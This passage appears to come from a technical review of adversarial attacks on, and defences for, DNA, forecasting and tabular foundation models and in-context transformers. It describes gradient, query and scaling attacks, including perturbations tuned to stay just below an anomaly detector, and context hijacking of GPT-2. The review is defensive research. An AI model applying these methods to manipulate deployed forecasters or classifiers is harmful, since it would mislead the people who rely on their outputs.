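| Training on TextFooler examples | 1.2 | 37.1 | 75.6 |
| FreeLB | 2.0 | 33.3 | 77.0 |
| ADFAR | 7.3 | 49.8 | 69.9 |
| Training on GenoAdv | 2.5 | 37.6 | 75.2 |

Every defence helped against TextFooler and PGD, but almost none helped against BertAttack. The difference was most extreme for HyenaDNA. After training on TextFooler examples, it kept 84.2% of its accuracy under TextFooler, up from 11.6%, but only 0.8% under BertAttack. GenoAdv includes BertAttack examples but still barely improved the result against that attack. This fits the suspicion that BertAttack changes too much of the sequence for any model to resist.

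Luo and colleagues report that GenoAdv improves on training with TextFooler examples alone by 34.71%, but in their results the average over all models and attacks rises only from 38.0% to 38.4%.

Luo and colleagues also found that models became harder to attack after quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. With 8-bit numbers, TextFooler's success rate against DNABERT-2 fell from 92.4% to 19.9%, although BertAttack's success rate against the larger Nucleotide Transformer barely changed (99.9% to 99.4%). They suggest that quantisation creates flat regions where small changes to the input don't affect the loss. But, as with gradient masking, there may still be harmful changes that the attack failed to find. TextFooler selects what to replace by measuring shifts in the model's output, and rounding can hide those shifts. A simple check would be to test the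 quantised DNABERT-2 on sequences that fooled the original.

### Input size, access and what remains untested

Across the numeric families, smaller changes do damage when the input is larger. Zhang and colleagues let 128 values move by half a standard deviation, on one reading of their budget. Cong and colleagues moved the 17,600 values of a typical movement recording by a tenth of a standard deviation. For GenCast, with more than 10 million values, a change of about 4% of the ordinary error was enough. The linear account predicts this order, since under the $\sqrt{d}$ rule a model with 10 million inputs is about 280 times as sensitive as one with 128. The pattern is only suggestive, because the researchers chose their budgets for different reasons and GenCast's repeated forecasts can compound a small error. The comparison also leaves out DNA models, which don't fit on this scale.

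The attacks on GenCast, FourCastNet and the EEG encoders all rely on public weights. Keeping the weights secret would protect a weather model more than it protects a commercial forecaster such as TimeGPT, which anyone can query for a fee. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that 1,000 queries to a weather model would take about 500 days, because a weather service issues a new forecast only every few hours. Keeping the final EEG model secret helps much less, because the encoder inside it is public.

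The DNA results are the only defence results in this section that come from pretrained models. They show limited method transfer, because procedures from language processing also worked on DNA, but mainly against some attacks. The EEG setting would be a good place to test weight transfer within one kind of data. Private models built on a shared encoder already inherit its weaknesses, so researchers could adversarially train the encoder once and measure how much robustness those models inherit.

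## Adversarial training of forecasting models

Adversarial training made some small tabular networks much more robust, although one very cautious version of it did little for TabPFN and TabICL. For a forecaster, the method solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is the context and $y$ is the series of values that actually followed. The formula looks the same as the one for images, but it has different consequences when the output is a number.

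### What changes when the output is a forecast

Image classifiers usually train on a loss that penalises a low probability for the correct class. Forecasters use squared error, a likelihood or, in most of the newest models, the quantile loss. For a forecast $\hat y$ of quantile $q$, this is

$$\ell_q = \max\big(q\,(y-\hat y),\; (1-q)\,(\hat y-y)\big).$$

Under the quantile loss, if the model puts the 90% quantile at 10 and the outcome is 12, the penalty is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. If the outcome is 8, the penalty is 0.2. The choice of loss affects which attacked examples dominate training. With squared error, an example whose error is ten times as large produces a gradient with respect to the forecast that is ten times as large, so a few badly damaged series can dominate the weight updates. With the quantile loss, the size of this gradient never exceeds 1, however large the error.

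Developers cut their training examples from recorded series, so unlike a live attacker they know $y$ and can use it to compute the attack. They can also train against an attack that pushes the forecast away from the clean one, such as the one in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022), because

$$|f(x+\delta)-y| \;\le\; |f(x)-y| + |f(x+\delta)-f(x)|.$$

If a model's forecasts are accurate on clean data and change little under attack, they are also accurate under attack. A model that always forecasts the same number is unaffected by attacks but useless, so training has to reduce both the error on clean data and the change in forecasts under attack.

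The harder problem is that some changes to the input should change the forecast. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* allows for this in its general definition of robustness, which pairs each change to the context with a matching change to the forecast. For example, adding 5 to every past value could require adding 5 to the forecast. For attacks, however, the definition requires the forecast to stay the same. Adversarial training does too, because it keeps $y$ fixed however the attacker alters $x$.

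Adversarial training can make forecasts less accurate on clean data, as a simple example shows. Suppose that a river's level today varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and that tomorrow's level is today's plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres (both normally distributed). On clean data, the best forecaster multiplies today's deviation from the mean by 1. If an attacker can alter the reading by up to 0.5 metres, the weight that minimises the mean squared error under attack is about 0.73. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.73 lowers the error under attack from 0.90 to 0.79, but raises the clean error from 0.25 to 0.32. When the river is a metre above its mean and the reading is unaltered, the robust model forecasts that tomorrow's level will be only 73 centimetres above the mean.

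Many foundation models can't learn to underreact in this way to a shift of the whole series, because their normalisation passes the shift on to the forecast, whatever their weights are. An attacker who can shift every value by half a standard deviation can therefore always shift these models' forecasts by the same amount. Adversarial training could still remove amplification beyond that, such as the roughly tenfold response of TimesFM on the births data.

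Standard adversarial training may also train a forecasting model against the wrong attacks. It perturbs each training example separately, so it can change the same reading differently in overlapping inputs, whereas Su and colleagues require an attack to keep these changes consistent. The model may therefore lose accuracy to resist attacks that nobody could carry out by tampering with a sensor.

### Attacks through related series

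Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, attacked and defended DeepVAR, a small model that forecasts ten related series together. Their attacker can alter the histories of a limited number of series, but not the one whose forecast is the target. Someone might, for example, distort the forecast for one company's shares by trading in the shares of other companies.

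They built two attacks that limit how many series are altered. A fixed attack runs PGD on all the series, keeps the changes to the series with the largest total changes, and restores the rest. A random attack trains a small network that sets a probability of altering each series and draws the changes from a normal distribution. The probabilities add up to no more than the limit, so the attack stays within it on average but may alter more series in a single draw.

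Altering one of the nine other electricity series with the fixed attack raised the undefended model's error by 20%, and altering five doubled it. The random attack with a limit of five more than tripled the error. Liu and colleagues also computed a perturbation on a model that forecasts one series at a time. It did about a third as much damage as one computed on DeepVAR itself, so the damage depends on how the model links the series.

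The main defence is a contest between the attacking network, with weights $\phi$, and the forecaster, with weights $\theta$. In each round, the two solve

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim q_\phi}\,\|z'-z\|^2 \qquad\text{and then}\qquad \max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim q_\phi}\,\log p_\theta(z \mid x+\delta).$$

Here $z$ is the real future, $z'$ is a future drawn from the model's forecast, and $q_\phi$ is the distribution from which the attacking network draws its changes. The attacking network is trained to push the forecast away from the real future, and the forecasting model is trained to give the real future high probability despite the changes. The usual method instead computes the attack on each example from scratch. The defender doesn't know which series a real attacker will target or how many the attacker will alter.

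Liu and colleagues compared this defence with training on noisy data and with randomised smoothing, which averages the forecasts from many noisy copies of the input. The table gives the quantile loss relative to the size of the actual values, so lower is better.

| Data and attack | Limit on altered series | No defence | Noise in training | Smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
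| Traffic, no attack | 0 | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Traffic, fixed | 3 | 0.215 | 0.188 | 0.189 | 0.169 |
| Traffic, fixed | 9 | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Traffic, random | 3 | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.247 | 0.171 |
| Traffic, random | 9 | 0.408 | 0.354 | 0.338 | 0.191 |
| Electricity, no attack | 0 | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| Electricity, fixed | 3 | 0.456 | 0.366 | 0.376 | 0.378 |
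| Electricity, fixed | 9 | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Electricity, random | 3 | 0.725 | 0.574 | 0.458 | 0.808 |
| Electricity, random | 9 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

Adversarial training was the best defence whenever the attacker could alter five or more series. On the traffic data with a limit of nine series, it more than halved the error under both the random attack, which it was trained against, and the fixed attack, which it was not. The gains were smaller on the electricity data, and against the random attack with a limit of three, the adversarially trained model did worse than the undefended one. With a limit of one, all three defences did worse than the undefended model.

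Smoothing added little to training on noise. Both methods used a model trained on the same level of noise, so any difference comes from the averaging that smoothing adds. The two performed nearly equally on the traffic data. On the electricity data, under the random attack with five or more series, averaging raised the error by 10% to 22%. Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an attack can shift the smoothed forecast, but for ten series the limit becomes uninformative once the Euclidean length of the perturbation exceeds about a third of the noise level. The proof assumes noise of the same size on every value, whereas the experiments scaled the noise to each value.

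All three defences made the forecasts more accurate on clean data, by 20% to 33% on traffic and 20% to 25% on electricity. This suggests that the original DeepVAR was overfitting and that any disturbance during training would have helped. A foundation model trained on a vast collection of series would probably improve less.

The attacks were also weaker than they could have been, so the scores under attack are not worst cases. With a limit of three, the fixed attack on the traffic data lowered the error of both the undefended and the adversarially trained model, probably because it pushes the forecast towards a chosen target instead of directly maximising the error.

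### A state space forecaster and a stealthy attacker

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas applied adversarial training to Spacetime, a newer model that carries a hidden state from step to step. They trained it on one dataset at a time to forecast 12 steps from the past 84. They limited the attacker's perturbations by detectability instead of size, using PGD to enlarge each perturbation until just before a detector would raise an alarm. One detector is a small network that compresses and rebuilds the data, then raises an alarm if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original.

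Their defence first trains the forecaster on clean data, then attacks a sample of the training examples and fine-tunes the model to predict the true future from the attacked versions. For three of the datasets, the attacked examples made up only about 1% of the data. The table shows the mean absolute error before and after fine-tuning. The last column is the error under attack minus the clean error.

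| Dataset | Clean error | Error under attack | Error added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 → 0.0127 | 0.0692 → 0.0655 | 0.0572 → 0.0528 |
| River flow | 10.62 → 7.35 | 12.06 → 10.10 | 1.44 → 2.75 |
| US births | 379.1 → 366.1 | 380.3 → 367.2 | 1.2 → 1.1 |

After adversarial training, the error under attack fell on all three datasets, by 3% to 16%. Most of this drop does not reflect greater robustness, although Anand and Pappas interpret it that way because the attacks were the same size before and after training. On river flow, the model became much more accurate on clean data, but the attack added almost twice as much error as before. On births, the attack added about one birth to an average error of 379, so there was almost nothing to defend against. The model resisted the attack better only on the traffic data, where the attack added 8% less error but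 the error on clean data rose by 6%.

Anand and Pappas attribute the better clean forecasts to reduced overfitting. Extra training alone might have had the same effect, and they don't report a model given the same amount of fine-tuning on clean data. *Robust Forecasting for Robotic Control* (2022) controls for this better by comparing adversarial training with training on random noise and on more clean data, with the same number of examples added in each case.

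The results of a fourth test, on one customer's electricity use, don't include the undefended model's error under attack, so they can't show whether fine-tuning helped. Anand and Pappas instead compare versions of the defence by dividing each model's error under attack by the size of the attack. The version trained against the rebuilding detector scored 0.35, and one trained against ordinary size-limited attacks scored 0.39, a difference they describe as an improvement of about 10%.

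However, the error under attack includes the clean error, which makes up a larger share of it when the attack is small. The attack had a size of 634 on the first model and only 397 on the second. Subtracting the clean error first gives 0.28 for the first model and 0.27 for the second, so the advantage disappears. These results are not good evidence that training against a detector works better than the usual method.

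### An attack without a model

Anand and Pappas also describe an attack that needs no access to the forecaster. It multiplies the whole history by one factor and relies on the forecast growing in proportion. Suppose that the detector raises an alarm when the Euclidean length of the forecast error exceeds 10, and that the true future has a length of 100. If the model is accurate, multiplying the history by 1.09 produces a forecast with a length of about 109 and an error of about 9, just below the threshold. (The attacker still needs the true future, or a good guess at it, to choose the factor.)

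On the undefended model, this scaling attack produced errors 1.4 to 3.8 times as high as those under PGD across the three datasets. On births, the error was 922 under the scaling attack and 380 under PGD. Since such a simple attack did more damage than PGD, PGD missed harmful changes. It may have failed completely on river flow, where the reported error under PGD was 8.89, below the undefended model's clean error of 10.62. These PGD attacks were run against a different detector from the PGD attacks in the table above, but they used the same algorithm, so the improvements in the table may also be due to weak attacks.

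Anand and Pappas don't report how the fine-tuned models handled the scaling attack, but adversarial training seems a poor remedy for it. If electricity use really has been 9% higher all week, a good forecast for tomorrow should be higher too, and a model trained to ignore the increase would forecast too low whenever demand grew. Checking the level of the incoming data against an independent source, such as a second meter, would be more useful.

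### Fine-tuning pretrained forecasters

The central result for foundation models comes from Zhang and colleagues. In the May 2025 version of their paper, they tested no defences and left adversarial training to future work. In the abstract of the December 2025 revision, they report that simple adversarial fine-tuning takes few resources and brings "substantial robustness gains, even with out-of-domain data". The abstract doesn't name the fine-tuned models or give the budgets, the size of the gains or the effect on clean accuracy.

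A large average gain in robustness could come from a single model. In the May tests, the four forecasters attacked with PGD had an average relative error deviation of 8.7, nearly all of it from TimesFM. Reducing TimesFM's score to Moirai's 0.92 would cut the average by 92% without making the other three models more robust. TimesFM also has the most room to improve through fine-tuning, because its forecasts moved much further than the altered data justified. UniTS has little room to improve, and a defence that made it even less responsive might stop it from following real changes.

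The reported gains are evidence that adversarial training carries over from images to pretrained forecasters. They go beyond the results for DeepVAR and Spacetime, which were trained on one dataset at a time and were not used to forecast unfamiliar series.

The phrase about out-of-domain data is a separate claim, about domain transfer. It presumably means that a model fine-tuned on attacked series from one field, such as energy, also resisted attacks on series from another, such as retail sales. If so, fine-tuning must have corrected something general in how the model responds to its context, such as oversensitivity to how it normalises the series. Neither claim involves weight transfer, because the forecasters didn't inherit robust weights from an image or language model.

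### How to attack the defended model

Zhang and colleagues also don't say in the abstract how they attacked the fine-tuned models, and the significance of these gains depends on that. A sound evaluation would at least compute new perturbations on the fine-tuned weights. Ordinary fine-tuning can make perturbations computed on the old weights less effective without adding any robustness, as it did for the brain-signal models built on a public encoder.

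Testing the fine-tuned models with new gradient attacks wouldn't be enough either, because fine-tuning against PGD rewards any change to the weights that makes PGD fail, including changes that only make the gradients misleading. This has happened in image networks trained on one-step attacks, which sometimes resist those attacks almost perfectly but fail under PGD. The fine-tuned models therefore also need to be tested against SimBA, which did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did, or a stronger query attack.

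Some tests should also use a larger budget than training did. A model fine-tuned on changes of 0.25 standard deviations might resist changes of that size but fail at 0.5. Its robustness would be more convincing if it faded gradually as the budget grew than if it collapsed just beyond the training budget.

Forecasting models need further testing that image classifiers don't. Zhang and colleagues alter the most recent values by default. A model fine-tuned on such attacks could learn to give recent values less weight and rely more on older ones. It would then do well against the same attack but badly against one that altered the start of the context. It would also react late when a real trend reversed. Researchers could test for the first problem by attacking different parts of the context. They could test for the second by measuring clean accuracy just after sudden real changes, because an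 average over the whole dataset might hide the loss.

Clean accuracy matters more for a foundation model than for DeepVAR, because people use it on series the developers never saw. Fine-tuning on attacked electricity data might preserve accuracy on electricity but reduce it on hospital admissions. A fair estimate of the lost accuracy would therefore require tests in many fields, including ones not used in fine-tuning.

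### Whether it costs too much

Zhang and colleagues say that fine-tuning takes little compute, and a rough calculation supports this, at least for the models they attacked. This matters because adversarial training has a reputation for needing a lot of compute, which would be a serious objection to using it on large forecasters. Liu et al., who attacked TimeGPT and forecasters built from language models, call for robust defences in their abstract but make no claim there about how much compute adversarial training needs.

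A transformer needs about six arithmetic operations per parameter and token for one forward and backward pass. The 200-million-parameter TimesFM reads 128 values as four tokens, so each pass takes about 4.8 billion operations. With a ten-step attack, each training example needs 11 passes, ten for the attack and one for the weight update. Training on 100,000 examples therefore takes about $5 \times 10^{15}$ operations, or about nine minutes on a processor that sustains 10 trillion operations per second.

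Other choices would take longer. Using 300 attack steps, as Zhang and colleagues did in their tests, would take about four hours. Training a model of the same size that treats every value as a separate token would take closer to five hours, even with only ten steps. These are still small amounts of computation for a company that can pretrain a forecaster. Adversarial pretraining would require far more, because an 11-fold increase would apply to the whole original training run.

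The objection is stronger for forecasters built from language models. Time-LLM keeps its language model frozen, but every gradient step of an attack still has to pass through it, and a language model with 7 billion parameters needs 35 times as much computation per token as TimesFM. Only OpenAI could adversarially train a forecaster built on GPT-4, because nobody else has the weights.

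## Whether robustness carries to new tasks and new kinds of data

Adversarial pretraining would take much more computation than fine-tuning, but developers would need to do it only once. If the model then stayed robust on new tasks, a bank or a hospital could use it without running any attacks of its own. Among pretrained forecasters, the only sign that robustness carries over is the gain on out-of-domain data that Zhang and colleagues report after fine-tuning. Most of the other evidence comes from transformers simple enough to prove theorems about.

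### How one example can hijack a prediction

In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to do linear regression from examples in their context. Each task has its own hidden weights $w$. The model receives 40 examples, each with 20 features $x_i$ and a label $y_i = w^\top x_i$, and predicts the label of a new row, $x_q$. In a hijacking attack, the attacker alters one or more examples to make the model output a number the attacker has chosen.

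The simplest of these models has a single attention layer without the softmax. Earlier theoretical work had shown that ordinary training teaches it to perform one step of gradient descent on the examples. If the step has size $\eta$ and starts from weights of zero, the prediction is

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q),$$

where $M$ is the number of examples. Every example contributes its own term, and nothing caps the size of a term. An attacker who controls a single example can therefore pick a label that brings the total to any number. Anwar and colleagues prove that this works at every point in training, and that the attacker can instead keep any nonzero label and choose the features.

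The proof doesn't limit how large the change may be. Suppose the step size is 1. The labels and the products $x_i^\top x_q$ are both typically about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ in size. To move the prediction by 4.5 through a typical example, the attacker must change its label by 40, which would stand out among labels that rarely exceed 14. A less noticeable attack keeps a label of 4.5 and sets the example's features to twice those of the new row, which contributes $4.5 \times (2 \times 20)/40 = 4.5$. Most of the altered values would look normal individually, but the row as a whole would be unusually large. Both attacks are more like the false rows that Alparslan planted in tabular contexts than the small changes that PGD makes.

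### Adversarial training of larger transformers

Anwar and colleagues also used gradients to attack eight-layer transformers built like the language model GPT-2. Altering one example's features was generally enough to bring the output close to the target, but attacks on labels had to alter several examples.

Adversarial training improved robustness a lot. For each training task, a five-step gradient attack altered one or three of the examples, and the model learned to predict the correct label despite the changes. Models trained against three altered examples were also much more robust to seven. Training on altered features reduced clean accuracy only slightly, and training on altered labels reduced it somewhat more. Training against one of these attacks gave only modest protection against the other.

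Every test task had new hidden weights, so the robustness extended to unseen tasks, though all were linear regressions. The attacks used gradients both in training and on the trained models, so a query attack would be a useful check for gradient masking.

Adversarial fine-tuning worked about as well as adversarial pretraining. Adversarial pretraining took 500,000 steps, while the fine-tuned models had 500,000 ordinary steps and then 100,000 adversarial ones. If each adversarial step needs six passes (five for the attack and one for the update), the fine-tuned models took 1.1 million passes in total and the adversarially pretrained models took 3 million. If the result holds for foundation models, developers could add robustness to a finished model and avoid most of the extra computation.

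Two other results are relevant to forecasters. When the attacker could alter a fixed share of the examples, a longer context made no clear difference, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that error rose sevenfold when they lengthened the history and let the attacker alter half of it. So a longer context doesn't necessarily make a transformer more vulnerable, even if the attacker can alter more of it. Attacks also transferred well between small transformers but poorly between large ones, even when the large ones differed only in their random starting weights. Attacks may therefore transfer poorly between forecasters even if those forecasters split and scale their input in the same way.

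The benefit of depth seems to depend on the attack. Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding layers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, prove that deeper linear transformers do better against examples that are correct but misleading, such as rows just across the boundary from the new one. Their proof treats each layer as one step of gradient descent, and with more layers the model can take finer steps, which such examples disturb less. They also tested GPT-2, which normally names tennis as Rafael Nadal's best sport. The 12-layer version switched to basketball after reading twice that Nadal is not good at basketball, and the 36-layer version after reading it 11 times. (The larger version is also wider, so depth may not be the only cause.)

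Adversarial training of this kind also works outside regression. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, presented at ICML 2026, trains a transformer that chooses actions based on past rewards, alongside a population of attackers that falsify those rewards. The trained model outperformed standard algorithms for the same problem, including some designed for contaminated rewards.

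### Learning which columns to trust

In Djilani and colleagues' tests of TabPFN, the attacks changed the new row but not the labelled rows. *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) analyses this case for a transformer with one linear attention layer.

In each of Kumano and colleagues' pretraining tasks, one column equals the label ($1$ or $-1$) and all the others are only weakly correlated with it. The strong column differs from task to task. The model reads $N$ clean labelled rows and predicts the label of a new row, in which the attacker may change every value by up to $\epsilon$. The researchers worked out the best possible weights for this model, with and without attacks in pretraining.

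Without attacks, the model's output is the sum of the new row's values times a positive number. It gives every column the same weight, so many small changes to the weak columns can outweigh the strong one. With attacks of moderate size, the output becomes

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(y_n + \sum_i x_{n,i}\Big)\,(x_n^\top x_q).$$

The adversarially pretrained model weights each column by how closely it has followed the label in the context. It has learned a method for finding reliable columns, which it can apply to a table it has never seen. Suppose strong columns have a typical size of 160/255 and weak ones 8/255. Ignoring constants, the ordinary model becomes vulnerable when there are more than 20 weak columns for each strong one, while the adversarially pretrained model remains robust with up to 400 for each strong one.

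The method also helped on real images, where each task was to tell two classes apart. On handwritten digits, accuracy under attack rose from 4% to 72%, while clean accuracy fell from 94% to 93%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose less, from 21% to 34%, and clean accuracy fell from 68% to 64%.

The ordinary model is a weak baseline, however. Its output has the same sign whatever the labelled rows contain, so it doesn't use them to choose a class. It works on clean data only because the theory assumes that every useful column has already been flipped, if necessary, to rise with the label. TabPFN already learns from the labelled rows which columns matter, so adversarial pretraining would probably help it less.

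The robust formula also has the weakness that Anwar and colleagues describe. It still sums over examples without capping how much each one contributes, so an attacker who can enlarge the features of one labelled row can control the answer. Robustness to changes in the new row does not protect this model against changes to its context.

Training against attacks that are too large also fails, because the best weights are then all zero and the model gives the same output for every row. With enough weak columns, this happens even when the attacks are no larger than the weak columns' own values.

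### The October 2026 theorem

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, extends the result to several layers and to columns of any strength. A row with label $y$ is

$$x = y\,U a, \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma),$$

so the two classes form two clouds of points on opposite sides of the origin. The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ are the same in every task, but each task has its own random rotation $U$. A new task is a rotation that the model has not seen. The attacker can move the new row by a Euclidean distance of up to $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of columns, and can't touch the labelled rows.

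For a known task, the classifier with the lowest possible error under attack has the weights

$$U(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu.$$

$\tau$ is zero without an attack and grows with the attacker's budget. For example, suppose one column is strong but noisy, with mean 1 and variance 1, and another is weak but steady, with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. If the attacker can move a row by 0.51, $\tau$ is 1.

| Classifier | Weight on strong, noisy column | Weight on weak, steady column | Clean error | Error under attack |
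|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on clean data | 1 | 10 | 8% | 99% |
| Best under attack | 0.50 | 0.10 | 15% | 31% |

The classifier that is best on clean data relies on the steady column, which an attacker can easily reverse. Under this attack, every classifier has an error rate of at least 31%.

Kumano proves that one adversarially pretrained transformer can approach this limit on every task in the family, with no further training. With $T$ pretraining tasks and $N$ labelled rows in the context, its error under attack exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times

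$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N}.$$

The number of pretraining tasks and the number of labelled rows both have to grow, because the model learns the general method from pretraining and the rotation from the labelled rows. Ordinary pretraining leaves a fixed gap even with unlimited tasks and rows, except in special cases such as when all columns have the same variance.

The theorem requires that the attacker can't cancel the whole difference between the classes. It also requires at least as many layers as there are different variances among the informative directions, so two in the example above. Finally, it assumes that training finds the best possible weights. Kumano proves this only for gradient-based training of a two-layer model in which one set of weights is trainable.

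In this theory, a robust model is less accurate on clean data and needs more labelled rows. In the example, robustness raises the clean error from 8% to 15%, and more data doesn't remove this increase. One labelled row is enough to get within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error on clean data, but under attack the number of rows needed grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. That comparison assumes an attacker who can cancel almost all of the difference between the classes, so it may overstate how many extra rows are needed for weaker attacks.

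A simulation with 100 columns shows both costs:

| Labelled rows | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: attacked | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |

With only 10 labelled rows, adversarial pretraining made little difference. More rows made the ordinary model more accurate on clean data but less robust, although its scores under attack varied a lot between runs. This is probably because a model needs many examples before it starts to rely on columns that are weakly but consistently predictive.

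### How far this is from TabPFN and TimesFM

Kumano's most realistic experiment used six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention. It turned each image into a row of numbers (512 for the two collections below) and gave the model 100 labelled rows from two classes, so the task looks much like the ones TabPFN performs. The test classes did not appear in pretraining.

On the image collection Tiny ImageNet, adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, another image collection, it raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. Robustness therefore carried over to new classes within one collection of photographs. All the attacks used gradients.

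TabPFN and TabICL have to handle a much wider range of tasks than the theorem covers. Their tables differ in the number of columns, mix numbers with categories, and have labels that depend on the columns in complicated ways. The theorem's tasks differ only by a rotation, which mixes the columns together and makes little sense for columns such as age and income.

The theorem's setting is even further from that of TimesFM, because a forecaster has no separate new row. The attacker alters the past values, which are the context that the theorem assumes to be clean. The setting of Anwar and colleagues is closer, since their attacker alters the context and their model predicts a number. However, their attacker can make large changes to a few examples, while forecasters face small changes to many values.

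Still, the theory suggests a simple experiment on a real tabular model. Developers could pretrain on artificial tables, as they do now, but attack the unlabelled rows:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(\mathcal{D},\,x,\,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; -\log q_\theta(y \mid x+\delta,\, \mathcal{D})\Big].$$

This kind of training changes the model's weights and keeps the labelled table $\mathcal{D}$ clean, whereas adversarial in-context learning alters the table and keeps the weights fixed. No version of TabPFN or TabICL trained in the first way appears to have been published. Djilani and colleagues fine-tuned against attacks on one dataset at a time, so their results don't show whether robustness would carry over to another.

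### Adversaries that choose hard datasets

Some tabular models have "adversarial" pretraining, but the adversary chooses which artificial datasets the model trains on rather than altering rows to fool it.

*Zero-shot Meta-learning for Tabular Prediction Tasks with Adversarially Pre-trained Transformer* (Wu and Bergman, 2025) introduced the earliest of these, the Adversarially Pre-trained Transformer (APT). Small random networks generate both the columns and the labels of TabPFN's artificial datasets. APT trains some of these networks to generate datasets on which the main model does badly. Over time, they might produce only datasets in which the columns have nothing to do with the labels, so Wu and Bergman restart them regularly. They report that this training improved TabPFN's predictions in both classification and regression.

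Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025), in *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, deal with unlearnable data more directly. Their method, RTFM, looks for datasets on which TabPFN does worse than it should. It measures this by the gap

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{TabPFN}) - \min_k \mathcal{L}(f_k),$$

where the $f_k$ are conventional models, such as XGBoost, trained on the same dataset. If the labels are coin flips, no model can be expected to beat a loss of about 0.69, so the gap is close to zero and the adversary gains nothing by choosing that dataset. Each round tries 100 settings of the generator, such as the number of columns and the share of categories, and measures the gap on 20 datasets for each. TabPFN then trains mostly on datasets from the settings with the largest gaps.

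*RAD-TFM* (Peroni, Le and Sheinin, November 2026) also keeps the artificial datasets similar to real ones from a chosen field, such as healthcare. Both papers measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive row above a random negative one. Their headline figures are normalised so that the worst model on each dataset gets 0 and the best gets 1. The table shows TabPFN version 2 before and after RAD-TFM on three collections of datasets.

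| Collection | Normalised AUC | Ordinary AUC |
|---|---|---|
| TabPertNet | 0.731 → 0.849 | 0.802 → 0.819 |
| TabArena | 0.883 → 0.942 | 0.873 → 0.877 |
| PMLB | 0.889 → 0.907 | 0.909 → 0.912 |

RTFM raised the normalised score from 0.748 to 0.817 across TabPertNet and from 0.903 to 0.930 across TabArena, but normalisation makes the gains look much larger than they are. On one dataset in the RTFM tests, seven models scored between 0.988 and 0.992, so TabPFN's rise from 0.991 to 0.992 counts as a normalised gain of 0.25.

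Only part of RAD-TFM's gain comes from the adversary. Across all the datasets, either choosing hard settings or matching a field raised TabPFN's ordinary AUC from 0.878 to 0.882, and doing both raised it to 0.885. On foreign-exchange data, RAD-TFM did not help until Peroni and colleagues added a generator that produces patterns over time.

These gains are improvements in prediction on unaltered rows, so they aren't evidence of resistance to attack. An adversary that picks a dataset with many categories doesn't search for the small change to a loan application that would flip the decision, so the model isn't trained to withstand such changes.

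Better accuracy could even make a model easier to attack. In the two-column example, the most accurate classifier on clean data has a weight of 10 on the column that an attacker can most easily reverse. On the other hand, training on a wider range of unusual datasets might help a model handle altered rows. Running CAA, the combined gradient and search attack that Djilani and colleagues used, on TabPFN before and after RTFM would show which effect is stronger. Until that test is done, the word "robust" in the RTFM paper's title gives a company no reason to think the model is more secure.

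### Forecasting with an image model's weights

The results above concern new tasks on the same kind of data, not weight transfer from one kind of data to another.

VisionTS, a forecaster that Mouxiang Chen and colleagues described in 2024, is well suited to testing whether robustness carries over from images to time series, because it can forecast with an image model's weights unchanged. The image model is a masked autoencoder, trained to fill in hidden parts of photographs. VisionTS cuts a series into periods such as days and places them side by side as the columns of a greyscale image, with the right-hand side hidden. The model fills in the hidden part, and VisionTS converts its brightness back into forecast values. GPT4TS is less suitable because it retrains some of GPT-2's weights.

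There appears to be no published test of VisionTS with a robust image model. A robust image classifier can't directly replace the autoencoder, because it has no component for filling in hidden patches. Researchers would have to train the autoencoder itself against attacks that change the visible patches of photographs to spoil the reconstruction of the hidden ones. They could then run VisionTS with the ordinary and the robust autoencoders, attacking the input series in each case with both PGD and a query attack. A third autoencoder, given the same amount of extra training without attacks, would show whether any benefit came from the attacks or just from longer training.

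The perturbation limits usually used for images are large enough to be relevant to time series. By default, VisionTS scales a series so that one standard deviation covers about 9% of the brightness range. A limit of 8/255, or about 3% of the range, is therefore roughly 0.35 standard deviations of the series. If the limits in Zhang and colleagues' tests are in standard deviations, this falls between their two smallest.

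If the robust autoencoder withstood every change of that size to such an image, it would also withstand the corresponding changes to the series. The exception is a shift of the whole history, which normalisation would still pass on to the forecast.

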